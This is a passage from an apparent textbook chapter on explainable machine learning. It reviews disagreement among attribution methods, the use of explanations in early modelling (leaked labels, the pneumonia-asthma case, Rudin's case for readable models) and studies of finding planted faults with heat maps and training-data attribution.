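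They also asked 30 data scientists to predict the behaviour of a loan model. Each person saw four group explanations from one of three methods. For each of ten applicants, they picked the most similar group and guessed the model's estimated probability of repayment. Those who used the tree method picked the right group about 7 times out of 10. Those who used the other two methods were right fewer than 3 times, close to the 2.5 expected from random guessing. With the tree method, the mean squared error of the probability guesses was 0.036. The paper describes this as very low, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 19 percentage points.

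Other methods look for groups in which a feature has a consistent effect. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, show that this can also bring different attribution methods into agreement. They distinguish three ways of crediting a feature that interacts with others:

- A pure effect is the change in the average output when the analyst fixes only this feature.
- A full effect is the change when the analyst fixes it after all the others.
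- A partial effect, such as a Shapley value, includes a share of each interaction.

At *a* = *b* = 1 in the small model, the pure effect of *a* is 10 − 10 = 0, its full effect is 14 − 10 = 4 and its Shapley value is 2. But among the rows with *b* = +1, the model is 10 + 4*a*, and all three values are 4.

GRANITE searches for such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries many splits and keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen methods. Splitting the small model's rows on *b* removes the disagreement, although an ordinary tree-building algorithm might miss this split.

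Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals. The average effect of the hour hid the fact that rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Across three types of model and four pairs of methods, trees with up to three levels of splits reduced the disagreement to 2–16% of its original level. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that effects that change smoothly may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

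Explanations can also agree within a region only because the region has no differences left to explain. For the model 10 + 4*a* with *b* always equal to *a*, the marginal definition of a missing feature gave (4, 0) and the conditional definition gave (2, 2). After a split on *a*, each region contains only identical rows, so both definitions give (0, 0).

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues gave the conflict between attribution methods its common name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all thought the raw scores of different methods were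 not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| / *k*.

Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. For the two-year-old boy on the Titanic, LIME's two largest effects were sex and age, while SHAP's were age and class. Their feature agreement for *k* = 2 is ½, but their rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0, because age, the only shared feature, has different positions and opposite signs in the two explanations.

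Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news texts and one of images. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. For the news texts, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, was only 0.001.

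In a separate online study, 25 people (24 elsewhere in the paper) compared pairs of conflicting explanations. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. They often based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, a match with their intuition, or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

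The paper's introduction states that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution, and two proposed measuring fidelity or something similar.

### Disagreement without an error

We should expect some of the conflicts Krishna and colleagues measured even if every method works correctly. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

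In the scorecard, the gradient for an applicant with no missed payments is 3, because one more missed payment would add 3 points. The gradient multiplied by the input is 3 × 0 = 0. The Shapley value is 3 × (0 − 1) = −3, because the average borrower has missed one payment. The three scores differ in value and sign even though the model is a simple sum and each calculation is exact. They differ because the gradient measures sensitivity, while the other two measure a contribution relative to different starting points.

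Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such differences to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be missing;
- which reference input or dataset the method compares the prediction with;
- which path it follows from the reference to the input, as in integrated gradients;
- how it creates altered copies of the input, as in LIME;
- how it divides the output among a network's units when it passes the output back through the layers.

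They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct. They propose a checklist of ten items that studies should report with their attributions. Reporting the assumptions would let a reader see that the scorecard's 0 and −3 use different references. It would not reveal a programming error or an unstable sample, so an analyst should also repeat the calculation with the same settings.

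The same attribution method with the same settings can produce different attributions for two equally accurate models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found this mainly when the models were of different types.

### Should explanations agree?

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and letting the developer set how much disagreement remains. This could make a new model easier to explain, but it changes the model, so it cannot settle a dispute about one already in use. Agreement also doesn't prove that explanations are faithful, since two methods can share the same mistake. GRANITE leaves the model unchanged and narrows the set of cases that each explanation covers.

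Another proposal is to combine many explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* argues that no single explanation simpler than the model can stay accurate for every set of inputs. Its theorem covers an explanation that is nearly as accurate as the model overall but makes systematic errors in one region. The explanation's extra error grows in proportion as more inputs come from that region.

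For example, the surrogate that wrongly refuses everyone with a blank income field is wrong about 1% of applicants when 1% leave the field blank. If that share rises to 20%, it is wrong about 20% of applicants, although neither the loan model nor the surrogate has changed.

The paper's method uses three language-model agents. One writes explanations in words, another uses them to make predictions, and the third revises the instructions to make the explanations and predictions consistent. They repeat this until the prediction error stabilises, and the method then combines the resulting explanations. In tests on customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform, it predicted more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

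These results don't show that combining explanations resolves disagreements about an existing model. The paper defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data, but an auditor needs to know what the bank's model computes, including its mistakes. The theorem also applies to any combined explanation that still has a region of systematic errors.

Averaging scores that measure different things also makes no sense. The scorecard's 3, 0 and −3 average to 0, which would hide both the harm another missed payment would do and the advantage of having none.

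### Choosing the next explanation

Baniecki and colleagues use different explanations in sequence instead of combining them. They wrote a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which sequences of explanations are permitted. After an attribution for one case, the analyst can choose a feature and draw its ceteris paribus profile, or look at the features' importance across the dataset. After a ceteris paribus profile, the analyst can look at a histogram of the feature or its partial-dependence profile, and then compare the model with the data.

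They demonstrate the grammar on a model that estimates the value of football players. It valued Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros, and the analysis proceeded as follows:

1. Shapley values showed that his reactions and ball control raised the estimate most, while his age lowered it.
2. A ceteris paribus profile showed that his estimated value would vary more than threefold between the youngest and oldest ages.
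3. A histogram showed that most players in the data were younger, so the model might be unreliable near his age.
4. A partial-dependence profile showed that estimates for other players also fell with age, by a factor of about five.
5. A plot of actual values by age allowed a comparison with the data, in which younger players may also be less skilled.
6. Permutation importance showed that reactions, age and ball control were the most important features for players in general.

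The histogram is especially useful here because neither the attribution nor the profile shows how little data supports the estimate. The grammar suggests which explanation to look at next but includes no rule for deciding which to believe if two conflict.

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether a sequence of explanations helps people find wrong predictions. Thirty participants, many of them students, judged a random forest's predictions of acute kidney injury for 12 patients. Six of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants first saw a break-down attribution. The researchers then added a ceteris paribus profile for the most important feature, and finally Shapley values and a second profile. Participants could view dataset-level explanations throughout.

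| Explanations shown | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Break-down | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| Plus one profile | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| Plus Shapley values and a second profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first profile, which gives different information from the attribution. Adding Shapley values and another profile raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points but confidence by 5.8. For one patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% with the first profile and then fell to 33% with the final additions. Of the 21 people who commented on possible problems, 15 warned that too many explanations could overload the user.

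The study probably overstates the benefit. The researchers had three experts judge 24 patients and then picked the 12 on which the experts agreed most about what the explanations showed. All participants also saw the explanations in the same order, and no comparison group looked again at the break-down attribution alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from spending more time on each patient.

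## What do explanations add in early modelling?

In Biecek's crisp modelling phase, a team builds quick prototypes that it expects to replace, so it explains them mainly to learn about the data and the problem. For example, a bank might discover that it has been predicting late payments, although it loses money only on loans that borrowers never repay.

### Checking the data with a quick model

A random forest makes a good first prototype because it can fit curves and interactions that the developer has not specified. The developer trains it with default settings, ranks the features by permutation importance and plots the profiles of the most important ones.

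The ranking can expose a leaked label, a feature that reveals the outcome, usually because someone recorded it after the outcome was known. Suppose the bank's table includes the number of reminder letters each borrower received. Most letters went to people who had already stopped paying, so the prototype has an AUC of 0.97, and shuffling this column lowers it to 0.70. Unlike the memorised customer numbers in the earlier example, the letters are as important on the test data as on the training data, because both contain the leak. But new applicants have never received a letter, so the model would give almost every applicant a low risk.

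A high importance score doesn't prove that a feature is a leak, since missed payments on earlier loans are a strong predictor and the bank may use them. For each important feature, the team has to check whether the bank would know its value on the day of the decision. If several columns leak the same information, shuffling only one of them may have little effect.

The developer can look for useless features by adding a column of random numbers and seeing which features are no more important than the random column. A flexible prototype is better for this than a linear regression, which can miss a feature with a U-shaped effect. Two features that carry the same information can still both look unimportant, so the developer should retrain without the suspected features before the bank stops collecting them.

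Profiles can also reveal miscoded data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a generalised additive model with some interactions on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its curve for heart rate showed high risk below 30 and above 125 beats per minute but no variation between 40 and 120. The researchers checked the data and found no patients in that range. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, which apparently meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would produce a risk score even though its training data contained no such patient. A histogram would have shown the same gap, but not the risk the model assigns to heart rates within it.

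The records also listed missing blood urea results as 0, and the model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The zero therefore reflects a doctor's judgement, and this information would be lost if the hospital tested everyone.

To find missing interactions, the algorithm first fits a separate curve for each feature and then searches for pairs of features that explain the residuals. In the small model, this search would find the pair *a* and *b*. On the pneumonia data, the researchers kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.858. One pair was age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

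A simpler check is to compare an additive model with a random forest, since a much better result from the forest suggests that the additive model lacks an interaction. On these data, however, the forest's AUC was 0.846, lower than the additive model's, so the comparison would not have revealed the interaction between age and cancer.

### Showing the curves to experts

A domain expert can compare each curve with existing knowledge. Most of the pneumonia curves agree with it. For example, the predicted risk rises steeply for fevers above 40.5 °C and for urea levels that doctors associate with kidney damage or heart failure.

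The curve for age is harder to judge. It is flat up to 50 and then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which in the United States can change a person's health insurance. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact. The researchers trained 100 versions of the model on resampled data to see how stable the curve was. The versions agreed closely around 67 and less closely from 86 onwards. An apparent fall in risk above 100 is based on very few patients.

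Experts can find a plausible explanation for almost any curve, so their approval is weak evidence if they have already seen the result. It would be stronger if they first sketched the shape they expected. Caruana and colleagues propose training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

Modellers can also use the curves to correct experts' choices. For the original study in the 1990s, doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. Using these ranges instead of the exact values lowered the newer model's AUC by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression. A team planning a scorecard can therefore use the profiles of a flexible prototype to choose better ranges.

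### Asthma and pneumonia

That original study, a large project involving several institutions, is the source of the asthma example that Camburu recounts. It aimed to help hospitals admit the pneumonia patients who were likely to die and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

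The researchers also tested a method that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well.

The pattern was misleading because the model was supposed to help decide who needed hospital care. The data record deaths under the treatment patients received, but the decision depends on how many would die at home. Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care. If all of them went to intensive care, a model could learn only the 5% rate. Since this is below the average of about 11%, decisions based on the model would send them home, where their risk is 25%.

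Measuring accuracy on test data cannot expose this mistake. The patients in the test data received the same care, so a model that gives asthmatic patients a low risk scores better than one that doesn't.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

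Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again with their additive model, and its other curves gave some support to the earlier concern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly because these patients, too, receive earlier and more intensive care. The original researchers had not noticed either pattern.

In a readable model, an expert can delete or redraw the asthma term. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) deletes it and calls this a conservative edit, because asthma arguably should raise the risk. Dropping the asthma column and retraining is less reliable, because the model may learn part of the same pattern from a related feature, such as wheezing. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead suggests adding a feature highly correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the model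 would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

The case is strong evidence that someone should inspect what a model has learned before using it on patients, but weaker evidence that the model must be readable. The researchers could have changed the asthma value in the neural network's inputs and watched the output, then drawn a profile for each of the other features. But profiles can hide interactions, while the additive model's 56 graphs (46 for single features and 10 for pairs) describe it completely.

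### Should the model be readable from the start?

Before building a model for release, a team must decide whether to use only readable models or to choose any model and explain it afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models wherever decisions seriously affect people's lives.

She first argues that a model can often be made readable without losing accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were simple.

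Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation always matched the model, it could replace the model. Even one that reproduces the outputs may use different features, like the surrogate 10 + 4*b* for the model 10 + 4*a*. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

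Other explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight essentially the same parts of a picture of a dog. The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not why it assigns one label rather than the other.

People also make more mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. She thinks companies have little reason to offer such a model because they could hardly charge for its predictions.

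Biecek and Samek reply that this criticism applies to explanations that justify a model to its users. They agree that such explanations can create unfounded trust or hide that a model does not work. But developers use explanations to question a model and find its faults, and Biecek and Samek recommend this for every type of model, especially in high-stakes decisions.

Their reply doesn't fully answer Rudin, who also discusses developers. She points out that a developer with a black box and an incomplete explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Still, a wrong explanation does less harm to a developer than to a refused applicant. If an attribution suggests that the loan model uses postcodes, the developer can change the postcode and run the model again, which the applicant usually cannot do. This check protects against false alarms, but not against faults the explanation misses.

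Rudin's position is compatible with Biecek and Samek's during early modelling. Rudin accepts black boxes for finding out what performance is possible. A bank could therefore build a random forest, use explanations of it to clean the data, and then try to match its accuracy with a scorecard. Biecek and Samek would want the bank to examine the scorecard as carefully as the random forest.

They disagree about what to do if the scorecard is clearly less accurate. Rudin writes that she has not yet seen a high-stakes application that needs a black box, but her examples mostly use tables of meaningful features. The case for readable models is harder to make for images, and harder still for open-ended text, where no readable model can do what a large language model does.

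With tabular data too, an accurate model can be hard to read, even if it is of a type considered readable. Caruana and colleagues trained the same type of additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC of 0.783 was almost identical to that of the best black box, but it had over 4,000 terms. The researchers explained it one patient at a time, presenting the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than going through them all.

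### Who uses explanations, and when?

Interviews with practitioners suggest that developers use explanations mainly to find errors in models they have already trained. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) draws on 50 interviews in areas such as finance, insurance and content moderation. According to Decker and colleagues, the study found that machine-learning experts increasingly used explanations for debugging, while other groups did not yet benefit.

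In *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) describe the early stages in more detail. In August and September 2019, they interviewed 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company about projects with text data. While building a first model, researchers and developers wanted to know why it made its predictions and which features of language it had learned. One researcher had a visual tool for finding the parts of a language model that contributed to gender bias, so that the team could remove them and retrain the model.

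When the company demonstrated a prototype, clients asked mostly about data. Experts at a medical school wanted to know which public dataset the model was trained on, to judge whether it would work on their own documents. The project's researcher first showed them diagrams and equations, but after a few weeks she switched to examples and a general description. After release, clients asked for explanations mainly when an output surprised them, and they wanted to know which of the influential features they could change.

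The study cannot show how common explanations are, because the researchers recruited only people who had already explained a text system to someone. They also spoke to no clients or end users, so the evidence about clients' needs comes from what employees remembered.

In 36 interviews, Decker and colleagues found that data scientists use explanations mostly at the evaluation stage, but sometimes earlier, for example to find the features a first model depends on and then check the quality of those data more closely. Data scientists also found explanations more useful than descriptive statistics in conversations with domain experts, if the explanations used terms the experts knew. These conversations matter because a data scientist without access to an expert may need months to learn the subject. But interviewees saw little use for explanations in choosing a type of model or its settings. Methods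 that trace a prediction to individual training examples could help find wrong labels, but they were not yet popular.

The researchers work at Siemens, which also employed some of the interviewees. The paper reports 19 data scientists, its largest group, in the text but 11 in the table of participants.

More recent interviews suggest that the purpose of explanations is broadening. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 practitioners and then surveyed 50 others. The survey participants largely agreed (4.18 on average on a five-point scale) that industry now values explanations as much for winning users' trust as for maintaining models. However, the interviewees' ratings of explainability's importance ranged from 1 to 5, while all of them rated correctness 4 or 5.

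These four studies report what practitioners do and believe, but none measures whether explanations lead to better prototypes. Rudin's work on the power grid comes closer because she reports an improvement in predictions, but no second team tried the same task without interpretable models. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving two groups of developers the same data with a hidden leak, showing importance scores and profiles to only one group, and counting how many in each group find the leak.

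### What the tools cover

Developers may also explain little early on because their software offers little support for it. Paterakis and colleagues listed 112 questions that people might ask during a project and checked which ones they could answer with existing tools. The questions cover the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality and communication with users. The tools included explanation software and AutoML systems, which choose and tune models automatically.

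Open-source explanation tools mostly covered the model's output, while commercial ones were better at explaining data. AutoML systems generally did not make their learning process transparent, and only the commercial ones explained the data. Most open-source explanation tools also offered little on a model's quality, such as whether its errors are concentrated in one group. Microsoft's Responsible AI toolbox was an exception, with methods for analysing errors, fairness and data. Coverage remained low even when Paterakis and colleagues took the best tool of each kind for every topic. They also found that the tools did not suggest fixes for the problems they revealed.

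The five authors, three of whom work at JADBio, a company that sells AutoML software, chose the questions themselves and didn't test them on users. They also acknowledge that specialised tools cannot be expected to cover every topic. Teams may still run the checks that explanation software lacks, since an analyst can find missing values or outliers with any statistics package. Other questions on the list, such as whether the performance measure fits the business goals, need input from the bank's managers as well as software.

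## Do explanations help to find and repair faults?

Whether explanations help developers find errors in a trained model depends on the fault. Heat maps have exposed shortcuts that accuracy tests had missed for years, but in controlled tests people have overlooked planted faults even when shown explanations.

### A debugging sequence

Suppose a bank buys a smaller one, and its loan model starts refusing reliable customers. A developer could proceed as follows:

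1. Locate the errors. The residuals, grouped by origin, are largest for customers of the acquired bank.
2. Explain some of these cases. The attributions assign most of the risk to low income.
3. Form a hypothesis. The acquired bank may have recorded monthly income, while the model expects yearly income.
4. Test it by multiplying these incomes by 12 and running the model again.
5. Repair the cause, here by converting the column, and retrain the model if the wrong values were in its training data.
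6. Check the result on new cases from every group, since a repair can cause errors elsewhere.

The test in step 4 is essential because the attributions would look the same if these customers really were poor.

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes software for the first three steps, built with a New York hospital. The hospital wanted to use the drugs ordered in the emergency department to predict whether a patient would be admitted. For each patient, the software looks for a minimal set of drugs whose removal from the record changes the prediction. It then groups patients with the same explanation and calculates how often the model is right about each group.

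In one table, 28% of all patients were admitted. Of the 185 patients whose explanation was the antibiotic vancomycin, 74% were admitted. Of the 313 whose explanation was sodium chloride, 32% were admitted, so this explanation hardly separates patients who stay from those who go home. Some patients had identical drug records but different outcomes. No change to the model can separate these patients, so the hospital would need other data to tell them apart.

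### The horse and the copyright tag

Some faults cause no errors that a developer could locate. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches.

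The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the output score back through the model layer by layer, dividing it according to each unit's contribution, until every pixel has a share. For photographs of horses, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tag distinguished them from the other categories.

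To test the hypothesis, the researchers cut the tag out of the images. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. A shortcut that is also in the test data can improve a model's score, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a classifier of emotions in speech whose AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943 after the researchers added coughs to the happy recordings.

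### Clustering heat maps

Nobody can inspect the heat maps for a million images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class and shrink all maps to the same size.
2. Measure how similar the maps are and record the similarities between close neighbours in a matrix *A*.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2), where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of *A*.
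4. Look for a few eigenvalues near 0 followed by a jump, and inspect the corresponding groups.

If the maps formed *k* groups with no similarity between them, exactly *k* eigenvalues would be 0. Real groups overlap somewhat, so the analyst looks for a jump in the eigenvalues instead.

SpRAy found four groups of heat maps for the horse photographs. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and the remaining two highlighted the tag, in upright and in wide photographs. The researchers already knew about the tag, so SpRAy's discovery about the neural network is better evidence for the method. That network needed square inputs, so software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed that the network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when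 they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They scored each class by how clearly its heat maps separate into clusters, then checked 103 classes by hand. A high score was a strong sign of a possible shortcut, such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but some classes with very low scores also had one. The result is somewhat subjective because the researchers themselves decided what counted as a shortcut.

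They also tested the method on shortcuts they had planted. They trained ten models on handwritten digits, each time colouring 20% of the images of one digit. The heat maps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8, the clustering gave no sign of a shortcut, although the model often mistook other digits in the planted colour for an 8.

Distinct clusters can be harmless, too. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, which highlighted bare male torsos, came third. SpRAy therefore reduces the number of heat maps to inspect, but people still have to judge what the clusters mean.

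### Tracing predictions to training data

Heat maps do not reveal which training examples taught a model its behaviour. Training-data attribution does this by estimating how a prediction would change if someone removed an example and trained the model again. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition. For a training example *z*(*j*) and a test case *z*, it is

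τ = *L*(*z*; model trained without *z*(*j*)) − *L*(*z*; model trained on everything),

where *L* is the loss. A positive τ means that the example helped with this case, and a negative τ means that it did harm.

Computing τ exactly for 100,000 examples would require 100,000 retrainings. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed estimating it with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

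τ ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*(*j*)).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying *H*⁻¹ by the training example's gradient and dividing by *n* estimates how the parameters would change without that example. Multiplying the result by the test case's gradient estimates the change in loss on that case.

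We can check the formula on a model with one parameter, a constant prediction. For the outcomes 14, 6, 6 and 14, the best constant is 10, and its squared error on a new case with outcome 14 is 16. Removing one of the 14s lowers the constant to 8.67 and raises the error to 28.4, so the true τ is 12.4. The gradient for an outcome of 14 is 2 × (10 − 14) = −8, and *H* is 2, so the formula gives ¼ × (−8) × ½ × (−8) = 8. The estimate is poor because the removed row is a quarter of the data. With a thousand copies of each row, the true value of removing a single row is 0.008003 and the estimate is 0.008.

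*H* is hard to compute for large networks because a model with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries. Some algorithms therefore estimate the product of *H*⁻¹ and a gradient without writing out the matrix. Others ignore *H* and multiply gradients saved at several points during training. These shortcuts reduce accuracy, and researchers have found influence functions fragile in deep networks. Removing a single example may also change the model less than random variation between training runs does.

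Explanations are commonly used to find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and showed that influence functions could help find the flipped labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) measures success in such a test by how many flipped labels people find and how much the model improves after they correct them. Real mistakes may be harder to find than random flips, because annotators tend to mislabel ambiguous cases.

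Developers would like help with data problems, but few know that training-data attribution methods exist. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who used or built models in areas such as healthcare and autonomous driving. None had heard of these methods. Developers said they often traced malfunctions to their data, including missing values, wrong labels and dates that software had read as ordinary numbers. One developer doubted that finding a single example in a large dataset would be informative.

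A survey of 31 developers supports this. Each used a mock debugging tool to investigate a misclassified bird and a wrong credit score, and could display between one and ten training examples. They asked for all ten in 64% of the choices, and nobody asked for only one. They chose to estimate the effect of removing examples in 38% of cases, of giving them more weight in 39%, and of changing their labels in 23%. None of their choices matched the standard definition of τ, which measures the effect of removing a single example. The survey recorded only preferences and did not test whether ten examples lead to better repairs than one.

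### Tests with planted faults

If researchers plant a fault themselves, they know what a good explanation should reveal. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which Julius Adebayo co-wrote, tested attribution methods for images this way. The methods revealed a spurious correlation confined to one area of the image, but they did not reliably distinguish mislabelled training examples from correct ones.

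In another test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. The heat maps should change completely, because the network can no longer recognise anything, but some methods produced the same maps when the higher layers were random. These methods pass scores backwards through the network and add up only positive contributions, so their maps can outline an object that the damaged model cannot identify. Some versions of LRP also use only positive contributions, including one that Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to a network that plays video games. Anyone who finds a suspicious heat map should therefore check it by changing the input, as Lapuschkin's team did with the copyright tag.

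Heat maps also did little to reveal inputs unlike the model's training data. Pictures of clothing produced similar-looking maps whether the model was trained on clothing or handwritten digits.

The researchers then asked 54 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model to customers. Some models were normal, while others had random weights, had learned a spurious correlation or had another fault. Participants tended to recommend the normal model, but they relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right, so a model that names the right breeds for the wrong reasons could pass.

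Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, studied spurious signals that the analyst does not already know about. The models estimated a patient's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. For some models, the training images of pre-pubertal patients contained a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, so the models learned to rely on it. Adebayo compared three situations:

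- a faulty model and images with the signal, to see whether the explanation points to it;
- a faulty model and images without the signal, to see whether anything would alert an analyst who doesn't know about it;
- a normal model and images with the signal, to see whether the explanation raises a false alarm.

Attributions were effective only for signals that the analyst already knew about. Blur was especially hard to detect because it has no clear location. The attribution heat maps also highlighted spurious signals in normal models that did not rely on those signals. Neither concept-based tests nor rankings of influential training examples solved the problem.

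*Feature salience* (2026), a study of watermarks and image lightness, gives a possible reason for the false alarms. It concludes that explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is for the task. A heat map may highlight a conspicuous watermark whether or not it affects the prediction.

### Developers looking for bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners each spend an hour debugging a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had planted faults through their choice of training images. Every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. All the pine grosbeaks were red males, so the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. The practitioners could use heat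 maps, lists of the visual features associated with each species, performance tables and a search tool.

About two thirds of the participants found bugs. On average they identified 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful found up to seven. Their proposals were specific, such as splitting the pine grosbeaks into two classes. The feature lists helped to find common problems, while heat maps of single images were better for rare ones.

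But the participants missed important faults. Most started with the errors in the performance table, and considered that a correct prediction could rest on the wrong feature only when the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that any feature behind a correct prediction must be relevant, so they misjudged the features behind wrong ones. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked for confirmation and stopped searching for other bugs.

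The average probably overstates how much the tools help. The researchers discussed four failures with each participant and excluded from the plots three experienced people who found fewer than two bugs. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so we cannot know how many bugs the same people would have found from the images and the performance table alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends piloting a task without explanations first, to learn what they could add. It analysed an earlier experiment on judging the sentiment of texts and found that most explanations offered almost no useful information beyond what participants could work out without them.

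### Why unknown faults are harder to find

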